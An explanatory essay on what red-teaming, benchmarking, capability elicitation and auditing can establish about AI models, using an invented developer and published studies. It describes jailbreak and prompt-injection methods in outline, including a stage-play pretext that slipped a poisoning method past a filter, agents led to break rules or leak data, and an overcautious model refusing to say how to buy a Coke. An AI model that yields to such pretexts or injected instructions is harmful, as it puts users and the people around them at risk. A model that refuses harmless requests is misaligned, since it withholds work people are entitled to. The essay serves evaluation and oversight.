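# Red-teaming, benchmarking, evaluation and auditing in AI policy texts, and what each can establish

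## Four ways of examining an AI model

Companies and governments test artificial intelligence (AI) models to learn what the models can do and how they go wrong. The terms "red-teaming", "benchmarking", "evaluation" and "auditing" recur in the laws, executive orders and codes of practice that call for such tests. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen (2025) found, after her team had reviewed hundreds of assessment efforts, that people often use these terms as synonyms. But the activities differ in method, in who does the work and in what anyone may conclude from the result. "Evaluation" is the general name for all testing, but drafters who use it more narrowly usually mean either benchmarking or the search for dangerous abilities, which testers call capability elicitation.

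A model is a trained network, which is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the network turns a question into a useful answer. People almost always use a model as part of a system, which also includes the model's tools, filters and standing instructions, and the people who type into it. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model.

An invented example shows the difference. A developer called Alder has trained a language model, Heron, which writes text and computer code. Alder plans to sell it next month as a chat assistant, with a filter that blocks questions about weapons, and as a coding agent that can run programs on a customer's machine. In its published safety policy, Alder promises to test before release whether Heron could substantially help a novice develop a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if it could.

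Heron is one model in two systems, and a test of the chat assistant may not show how the coding agent behaves. The assistant's filter might block a question about nerve agents that the coding agent, which has no such filter, would answer in full. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), test results may depend substantially on how the testers configured the system and set up the test, and increasingly so as developers add tools, memory and long tasks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, extend the scope to the company. Thieves can steal a model from a developer with poor security, and a model that its developer uses only in-house can still do harm, so even a thorough test of one component leaves part of the risk unexamined.

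### Why governments rely on tests, and who runs them

Nobody can reliably predict what a neural network will do from its weights, so anyone who wants to know has to run it and observe its behaviour. Governments also face a timing problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma": models improve quickly while evidence of harm arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Testing a model before release may provide some evidence before harm occurs. In 2025, several developers acted on such evidence, releasing models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

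In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press compares AI safety with car safety. The US road-safety agency runs its own crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards. For AI, the federal government has mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. Under President Biden, leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, developers may choose to give federal agencies 30 days of access to certain new models before other selected partners receive them.

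Most testing begins with the developer, which has the fullest access and publishes its results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. But the developer also has commercial reasons to release the model, and Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a release early. Third-party evaluators have less of this conflict of interest, but they often lack the access they need, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

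Government institutes are more independent of developers, but they too rely on being given access. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has tested models before release since it was founded in November 2023, but it has no legal power to make a company hand one over (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Its access can also depend on a foreign government. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and withdrew the request only in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In November it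 had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported. Even so, the two institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

Auditing is the newest of the four methods, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls it "still immature". AI audits often lack the separation of roles that auditors in other industries expect. Under the June 2026 order, for instance, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for dangerous cyber capability and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outside body validates the arrangement.

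### The four activities

Red-teamers, who may be people or automated agents, try to make a model or system fail. They receive a target and some time, choose their own line of attack, and adjust it based on the result of the last attempt. A productive session ends with a record of a failure, detailed enough for someone else to reproduce it. Red-teamers study how the system behaves under attack rather than in ordinary use.

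In benchmarking, designers fix the tasks and the scoring rule in advance, and every model takes the same test, so the scores are comparable. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls benchmarking the de facto method of AI evaluation. A typical benchmark consists of separate questions with highly structured answers, such as a multiple-choice letter or a short paragraph. Marking thousands of paragraphs by hand is impractical, so evaluators often use another language model to mark them. The result is a number, which usually goes on a leaderboard.

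In capability elicitation, testers try to get the best performance they can from a model. They may undo its training to refuse, give it tools, allow it many attempts and rewrite the instructions until the results stop improving. They then compare the best result with a danger threshold, a level of capability at which a developer or government has said that extra safeguards or duties apply. Some then run an uplift study, in which volunteers work with or without the model and researchers measure how much it helped.

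An auditor starts from stated criteria, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the developer's own promises. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The auditor may run tests, but must also sign a conclusion and answer for it. A third-party evaluator can test a model skilfully without taking on that obligation.

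| Activity | Question asked | What goes in | What comes out | Who answers for it | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | How can someone make it fail? | Skilled attackers, time, a free choice of method | Failures that others can reproduce | The red team for the accuracy of its findings; the developer for the repair | "This failure exists" |
| Benchmarking | How does it score on these tasks? | Fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule | A score or a failure rate | Whoever ran the test and reports the score | "Failures occur at this rate under these conditions" |
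| Capability elicitation | What is the most it can do? | The model with safeguards removed, tools, expert effort | The best performance reached, set against a danger threshold | The developer or government body that judges whether the model has crossed the threshold | "The model can do this" or, with less certainty, "cannot" |
| Auditing | Did the developer meet the criteria? | Stated criteria, records, interviews, non-public access | A signed conclusion | The auditor | "The developer did what it was bound to do" |

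### Four kinds of claim

Alder's red team spends two weeks testing the chat assistant. On the ninth day, a tester asks for a poisoning method in the form of dialogue for a stage play, and the filter lets the answer through. She and a colleague both reproduce the result, which establishes that the failure exists. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that a model can produce it, but a clean result, a test in which nothing went wrong, is little evidence that it can't. If the testers had found nothing, Alder would therefore know much less than it might suppose. Alder also can't tell from the tester's transcript how often the assistant will fail in this way.

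Alder uses a benchmark to estimate a rate. It sends the assistant a fixed set of 1,000 harmful requests, once each, and the scoring program counts 12 harmful answers, a failure rate of 1.2 per cent. Treating the requests as independent draws from a larger pool gives an estimated range of about 0.6 to 2.1 per cent for the underlying rate. As Kaur argues, a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the procedure for drawing out harmful answers, the scoring rule, the sampling and the threat model (the assumption about who attacks and why). Changing any of these can change the measured rate even if the model stays the same.

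The size of the benchmark matters too. If the assistant failed on one request in 100, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 requests would be 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent, so a clean result would be good evidence against a failure rate that high. If it failed on one request in 100,000, the chance would be 99.7 per cent. Alder would learn almost nothing about failures this rare from a clean result, and one in 100,000 may be far too many if the failure is catastrophic.

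Neither exercise settles whether Heron could help somebody make a biological weapon. The assistant refuses to discuss the subject, but it may still have the ability. Alder's capability testers therefore take the model without its filter, train away the refusals, connect it to a library of laboratory methods and give it a hundred attempts at each of several hard problems. If Heron solves them, the testers can report that it has the ability to do so. If it fails, they have a weaker claim, whose strength depends on how hard they tried, because another team with better tools might have succeeded.

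Even a success is evidence about the model, not yet about the novice in Alder's policy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter standard for claims about people. Benchmark results typically support at most descriptive claims, which are statements about what happened in one sample under particular conditions. To claim that access to Heron caused novices to do better, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without it.

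The auditor checks whether Alder did what it committed to do. She reads Alder's policy, interviews staff and checks the dates in the test logs. She finds that the capability testers did careful work in March, but on a version of Heron that Alder kept training until May. Alder promised a test before release and did run one, though not on the model it is about to sell. Whether it met its commitment depends on the wording of the policy, and further testing of Heron would not settle that. Conversely, if Alder had promised very little, it could keep its word, receive a favourable audit and still release a dangerous model.

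In practice the activities overlap somewhat. A red-teamer may find an ability nobody had suspected, and an auditor may rerun a benchmark to check a published score. The method they used in each case still determines what they can claim, whatever their job title.

### What "evaluation" means

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defines evaluation in its glossary as an umbrella term for any systematic assessment of an AI system's capabilities, behaviours, safety properties or real-world effects. The term covers red-teaming, benchmarking, capability elicitation and any tests an auditor runs. The glossary also notes that some people use "AI evaluation" to mean only benchmarking. The industry's short form, "evals", varies in meaning too. It most often refers to benchmark-style tests, but some organisations also use it for red-teaming, studies with human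 participants and structured assessments of capability.

"Evaluation" can also mean a test against a danger threshold, because developers shorten "dangerous capability evaluations" to "evaluations".

Researchers who try to standardise the terms also disagree. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the umbrella term and divide it into evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of models, systems and organisations, and verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit, in their sense, can involve both. Schwartz and colleagues list "testing and evaluation" as a separate approach from benchmarking, suited to questions such as whether a summary is of any value to its users. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which places red-teaming within a broader category called "test, evaluation, verification and validation".

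Each of these schemes works by itself, but readers can misunderstand a sentence written under one scheme if they assume the definitions of another. Suppose Alder announces that Heron "passed its evaluations". An official who takes "evaluations" in the benchmark sense will think the model got a satisfactory score on a fixed test, while a colleague who works on biological weapons will think a skilled team tried for weeks to extract dangerous help from it and failed.

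## Red-teaming as a search for failures

### From war games to prompts

The term "red team" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop battle in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, American planners used a red team to play the Soviet Union, and after the attacks of September 2001 the Pentagon set up formal red teams to question its plans and assumptions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, which traces this history, dates the move into computing to the 1980s, when the National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to attack classified systems. A modern security red team imitates a real intruder and targets the whole organisation. It may look for flaws in software, slip into a building or trick an employee into giving up a password.

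AI developers adopted the term "red-teaming" but applied it to a narrower kind of work. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. They tried to get the models to misbehave, for example by confidently giving a wrong answer to a sum or revealing an invented credit card number. Participants didn't have to break into anything, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University noted afterwards that the exercise was closer to stress-testing software than to red-teaming in the security sense. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found that practitioners mostly used "AI red-teaming" as shorthand for adversarial testing through prompts, the messages users send to a model.

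Attacking a model with prompts and attacking the computers around it take different skills, and neither can replace the other. A team that prompts Heron for two weeks learns nothing about whether a thief could copy the model from Alder's servers. Some large companies call both "red-teaming". Google's account of its red team, for instance, covers attempts to steal a model and to plant hidden triggers in it. A reader who learns that a developer "red-teamed" its model therefore still needs to find out what the team attacked.

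### The steps of an exercise

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) draws on interviews with 26 people and observations of three public events. It reduces most exercises to four steps: organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and use the evidence to correct that behaviour and test later models. Each step involves choices that limit what the group can find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) turns these choices into a bank of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise.

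Alder starts with the threat model. For the chat assistant, it assumes a customer with no technical skill who wants to hurt someone. For the coding agent, the threat might instead be an outsider who hides instructions in a web page the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* warns that a tool built for one threat can mislead its users about another. For example, a tool that tricks an office assistant into emailing confidential files does not fully measure the risk that the assistant will destroy digital infrastructure while working for a well-meaning user. Alder should also write down at this stage how much risk it will accept, because it may otherwise be tempted to set the limit after seeing the findings.

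Alder then chooses a team. Feffer and colleagues found that organisers used hand-picked experts, crowds recruited online or at an event, or other language models prompted or trained to attack. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) gives the example of a health-care chatbot, where engineers from a rival company might spot different faults from an academic lab, and advocates for underserved patients would probably explore different concerns from either. Who employs the testers also matters. Alder's own staff may hesitate to recommend cancelling the launch, while outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to stop the launch.

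Most teams reach the model through an API, which lets their programs send it messages, and some experts also receive a version without safeguards. The test is realistic if the team's access and resources match those of the attacker in the threat model. Alder's customers will only have access to the chat window, so it makes sense for the team to test there. If Alder planned to publish Heron's weights, testing there would be far from enough, because anyone who downloaded the model could remove the filter and retrain the model.

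Testers work by trial and error. After a refusal, they guess at the reason and change the wording, the language or the pretext. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they repeat any attempt that succeeds. Software such as Inspect, from the British AI Security Institute, can automate the repetition, but CSET points out that the software can't determine which kinds of failure are worth looking for.

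Someone must then judge whether an apparent failure is real. For AI agents, *GreyZone* (2026) counts a leak of private data only if there is evidence that the data reached someone who should not have it. The agent's own statement that it disclosed the data is not enough. A run that timed out, or an attack that never reached the agent, also does not show that the agent resisted. With a chat assistant, the judgment more often requires subject expertise. A poisoning method can read convincingly but be useless, and Alder may need a toxicologist to tell the difference.

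Judges also need a rule for what counts as a failure. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers of a second public competition counted as a flaw any significant departure from the model card, a document describing how the model and its safeguards should behave. Participants had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce the bad output, so one bad answer was not enough. Even with these rules, a team of judges spent the whole weekend assessing the reports by hand.

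The severity of the stage-play failure depends on whether the poisoning method works, who could carry it out, and whether they could have found it in a library anyway. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises current exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it. Finding out would take an uplift study, which few red teams are equipped to run.

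Alder could fix the fault by training the model further, tightening the filter, monitoring conversations after release or withholding the product. Feffer and colleagues mostly found further training in the public record, and rarely found any mention of monitoring or of refusing to release a model.

Finally, the team attacks again. Repeating only the original prompt would show Alder only that the filter now recognises one play, so the testers try the same idea in other disguises. They also check that the repair has not made the assistant useless. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier safety measures that led a model to refuse to give information on buying a can of Coke. Alder could also collect the successful prompts into a fixed set and run them on every new version of Heron. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach"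 that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

### What a finding proves

A reproduced failure shows that a system can fail in that way, just as producing a number with a certain property proves that such a number exists. The finding stands even if the system refuses in a thousand other attempts, but it applies only to the version and settings that the team attacked.

When a red team reports no failures, it means only that its members thought of no attack that worked with the time and access they had. After a December 2024 workshop with participants from universities, government and industry, CSET (2025) observed that people often treat red-teaming as a guarantee. A developer that announces it will red-team a model for safety is promising to look for problems, but many listeners think it means the model will be safe afterwards. CSET suggests that teams testing safeguards also attack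 a version of the model without them and compare the results. If the unguarded version also produces nothing harmful, the team may have asked the wrong questions.

Red-teaming can give very different results depending on how many attempts the testers make. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Models committed 20 to 60 per cent of the violations on the organisers' list after a single query, and most models committed close to 100 per cent within ten. A team that stopped after one query for each violation would have missed many failures that up to nine more queries would have exposed.

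Limited time also affects which harms testers look for. Feffer and colleagues found that crowd workers with limited time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested. A report of no failures on those harder risks would then reflect the testers' lack of time more than the model's behavior.

The instructions given to red-teamers matter as well. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own subcategories. They then had one language model attack five target models, using the same procedure under 45 sets of instructions adapted from five real ones. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results from 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when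 the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. Definitions of harm were associated with a lower success rate, 15.1 per cent compared with 18.7 per cent without them.

On average, changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by about 1.31. The examples and definitions came with particular templates, so other features of those templates may explain part of the difference, and human red-teamers might react to instructions differently from a language model. Even so, when a team reports few failures of some kind, its instructions may be part of the reason.

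Kaur shows that how much a search should change anyone's mind depends on how differently it would turn out for a safe model and an unsafe one. A high rate of successful attacks is no guide to this, because a search that turns up something objectionable in every model cannot distinguish the safe ones from the dangerous ones. A report of no failures is stronger evidence of safety if the team would very probably have found a failure had there been one.

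Red-teaming does not show how often a model fails in ordinary use. To calculate that rate, testers need a defined population of inputs, such as all the questions customers ask in a month, and a fair way of sampling from it. Red-teamers instead choose inputs they expect to make the model fail, and drop a line of attack when it stops looking promising. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. They held 271,588 chats, made 67,634 submissions and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2 per cent of chats or 12.8 per cent of submissions, but neither figure measures how often the models would fail in ordinary use. Repeating one prompt many times does give a failure rate, as the DEF CON organisers required in 2024, but only for that prompt.

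### The 2024 survey and what has changed since

Feffer and colleagues wrote their question bank after finding little agreement about what red-teaming was. They studied six publicly documented exercises: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the 2023 DEF CON competition. They also surveyed 104 research papers and read the comments that companies, campaigners and members of the public sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after President Biden's 2023 executive order called for red-teaming guidelines.

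The six exercises differed in their purpose, which organisers often left vague, and in what they tested, who took part, what resources participants had and what happened to the findings. Two developers reported six to seven months of red-teaming before release, while crowd workers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases. All of the exercises found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

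Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition is disputed, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt solely with failures that the surveyors thought unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. Companies also objected to the vocabulary in their comments to NIST. Google complained that people used "red-teaming" as a catch-all for safety testing, which it called "confusing and potentially counter-productive". Google wanted external red-teaming only where it was necessary and technologically feasible, while many civil-society groups wanted outside stakeholders involved throughout development.

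The survey's subtitle asks whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater", the latter meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. Feffer and colleagues consider red-teaming valuable, and in every case they studied it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they think that using it as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries about safety verges on security theatre. They worked only from public documents, so they could not tell how well companies tested in private, and neither could a regulator relying on the same documents.

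Since then, red-teamers have turned increasingly to complete applications and agents. In a Singaporean public challenge in late 2024, for example, more than 350 participants in nine countries tested four language models for biased stereotypes, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). In the next challenge, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 countries looked for ways to make applications leak data. Researchers have also begun to study red-teaming itself. Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that a team's instructions would affect its findings, and by 2026 they had measured the effect.

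Reporting has improved less. Participants at CSET's workshop wanted developers to disclose enough for outsiders to assess an exercise, but accepted that some details could help attackers or expose trade secrets. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) drew on Microsoft's experience with more than 100 products and still described many open questions about how to conduct the work. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports* (Ji and Shea-Blymyer, DEF CON 34, 2026) again found that inconsistent reporting limited trust.

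### A public exercise

In the autumn of 2024, NIST piloted a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). In their write-up of the pilot, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications. For the red-teaming, NIST worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, which opened an online event to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled.

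The organisers needed tasks that the public could attack without producing anything dangerous, so they chose a television guide that must not reveal spoilers, a meal planner that must respect dietary needs, and a travel planner that must not invent facts. NIST (2025) explains that each was a stand-in. A plot twist, for example, represented private or dangerous information, and an invented landmark represented models' tendency to state falsehoods confidently. Participants could also score by making an application withhold something it should have shared, so an assistant that refused everything would fail too. After each task, participants reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks had taken.

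Judging was difficult even with such everyday tasks. Across all the pilot's tests, annotators recorded 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell in the other 111 cases (about 15 per cent).

Kennedy and colleagues argue that a broad public brings knowledge of local norms and settings that a developer's own team may lack. Several of them worked for Humane Intelligence, an organiser of the event, so they were partly judging their own work. Inviting everyone did not remove the need for skill. For a later exercise at a security conference, the organisers picked their team from the 30 highest scorers.

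### Harms that arise in use

A more basic criticism is that searching a finished model for bad outputs misses many of the ways AI does harm. Suppose a hospital uses Heron to summarise patients' notes. A red team might find nothing wrong with any of the summaries, but doctors might still come to rely on them so heavily that they stop reading the notes, which no prompt would reveal. CSET similarly argues that how much a model helps a cyberattacker depends partly on the network he is attacking.

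*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* calls for a much wider search, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. Later it would examine the training data, how people are likely to misuse or over-rely on the product, and whether anyone would notice if its performance slowly declined. This is closer to the military tradition, in which red teams question a plan before anyone carries it out. Singh and colleagues add that public exercises let people test only systems that companies have already built, which leaves participants little say in what gets built.

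Defenders of red-teaming can reply that it was never meant to be used alone. CSET described it in 2023 as one phase of a broader process, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* itself recommends pairing it with other tests. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) combined three kinds of test from the outset. Model testing would use a fixed list of prompts to confirm what an application could do, red-teaming would stress-test it, and field testing would show how people interacted with it in regular use. NIST expected the field tests to show what content people encountered, as well as how often and for whom interactions were beneficial or harmful.

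The results support the case for pairing. The table gives NIST's scores for one application in each task, based on the annotators' judgements. The scale runs to 10, and a higher score means more risk. NIST cautions against comparing one application with another, so comparisons should stay within a row.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
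| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

The travel planner would have seemed almost free of problems to anyone who saw only the fixed prompts. For the meal planner, the fixed prompts gave the worst score, and a red team alone would have missed how badly it handled some plain requests. Each task had only three to eight fixed prompts, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

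Pairing only partly answers the criticism. ARIA's field testers used each application for a short session and then filled in a questionnaire. That can show whether a meal plan ignored someone's allergy, but not whether the doctors in the hospital would stop reading their patients' notes, because that change would take months.

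## Benchmarking as a score on a fixed test

ARIA's fixed prompts were a small benchmark, with at most eight per task. Most benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of tasks but work the same way.

### From a concept to a score

Benchmark designers usually start with something they can't observe directly, such as reasoning or harmlessness, and look for tasks that can stand in for it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is solving word problems, and the metric is whether the model's final answer exactly matches the answer key.

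A benchmark can include only a sample of all possible word problems, and a poor sample limits what anyone can conclude from the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, whose questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore would not predict its performance on larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

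Testers also have to fix how each question is asked and what format the answer must take. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed asked for structured output, such as JSON, a data format for computers. A model that could otherwise answer correctly can lose the mark by misplacing a bracket. The test setup can affect a score considerably, which matters most when testers are trying to find the limit of a model's abilities.

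Benchmarks most often score answers by exact match with an answer key, and at least four in five of those reviewed did so for some of their questions. Others had a language model or a person mark the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check automated marks against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that evaluators who want to automate marking can end up testing what a machine can mark easily rather than what they wanted to measure.

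Answer keys can be wrong too. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models through 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. They found that the key was wrong on 63 of 69 disputed questions and that the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. Errors in about 1 per cent of the questions hardly matter when models score 60 per cent, but they could change the order of a leaderboard when the best models are a point apart.

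Evaluators then combine the marks, usually into a plain average, which can hide differences that matter to users. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, describes a set of models that averaged about 83 per cent on each of two groups of tasks. One group consisted of word problems about small tables, and the other asked whether an argument was logically valid. The models were more consistent when they repeated a table question than when they repeated a logic question. Somebody who needs the same answer every time might prefer to rely on them for tables, but the averages don't show this difference.

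The last step is to calculate the margin of error. Suppose Heron answers 80 per cent of 500 questions correctly and a rival model answers 83 per cent. The standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), or about 1.8 percentage points for Heron and 1.7 for the rival. If the two results were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap would be about 4.8 points, so the rival's 3-point lead could easily be due to chance. Alder could narrow the margin by comparing the models question by question, since both answered the same questions.

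The right margin of error also depends on the claim. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If Alder wants to know only which model does better on these 500 questions, the margin needs to cover only how the models' answers vary between runs. If it wants to say which model is better at questions of this kind, the margin must also cover the chance variation in which 500 questions were chosen. A difference between two models may therefore be statistically significant for the 500 questions but not for the wider population. Many published scores come with no margin of error. Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

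### Comparison, contamination and saturation

Because the test is fixed, a buyer can compare models from different developers, and a developer can compare a new model with an older one. Red-teaming results can't be compared this way, because each team chooses its own attacks. Benchmarks are also relatively cheap to run. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but notes that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

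But models can learn a test that stays the same. Benchmark questions, or text close to them, can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Bean and colleagues think this is likely even when developers act in good faith. Models did significantly worse on a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K than on GSM8K itself, which suggests that part of their original score came from memory. A developer can also fit its model to a benchmark without training on the questions, by keeping whichever training methods raise the score.

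The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024 and that became a standard figure in announcements of new models. OpenAI abandoned it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), calling it increasingly contaminated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) summarises OpenAI's findings that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected how much a model had already seen of the software projects involved.

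OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. It reported that the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Coding models improved a great deal in this period, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how much of the rise came from exposure to the tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, including checks for leakage and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions.

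Another remedy is to keep the questions private. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation gives models "blind" data that developers are not supposed to train on, beginning with images from quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026). The United States also has a classified benchmarking process. But outsiders can't check private questions. The Colorado researchers were able to find MMLU's wrong answers because anyone can download the test.

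Even without leaks, a benchmark can stop being useful because the leading models all do equally well. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has reached. They defined a saturation index as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

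That figure depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the top model scores 90 per cent on a 1,000-question benchmark and the fifth scores 88, the index is 0.94 (very high saturation) with this adjustment and 0.13 (low) without it. When they removed the adjustment, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

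Benchmarks with more questions were also less saturated, though this partly follows from the formula, in which a larger test has a smaller standard error. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the difference between age groups was modest and not statistically significant by itself. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones. Since only four of the 60 were private, this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't reduce saturation, and it isn't evidence about contamination.

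If a benchmark measures a well-defined task and all the leading models can now do it, saturation means the test has served its purpose. A regulator may still use it to check whether a model meets a minimum standard, even though it no longer separates the best model from the second best. Saturation is a problem when models with similar scores still differ in ways the questions don't measure.

### Construct validity

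A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests whose results they could not verify directly, such as personality tests. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, give an example in which a developer claims that its model is good at mathematical reasoning, but the benchmark measured how accurately it answered mathematics problems. A model could get the same score by reasoning or by recalling similar problems.

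Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark designers deal with this gap. They started with 46,114 papers presented at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Using keywords, a language model and then human readers, they narrowed these down to 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. 29 experts then reviewed those papers using the same list of questions.

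About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, so two benchmarks meant to measure it can rank the same models differently. In 61 per cent of cases the phenomenon was a composite of several abilities, which a single score can't separate. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-life tasks. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

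For the 46 papers that had two reviewers, agreement between the reviewers was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review's sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area, and only very large errors by the reviewers would overturn that finding.

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, despite the likely contamination. They have reservations about the step from "maths problems" to "logical reasoning", for which its designers gave less support. Validity in this sense depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same score can support a narrow claim while leaving a broad one in doubt.

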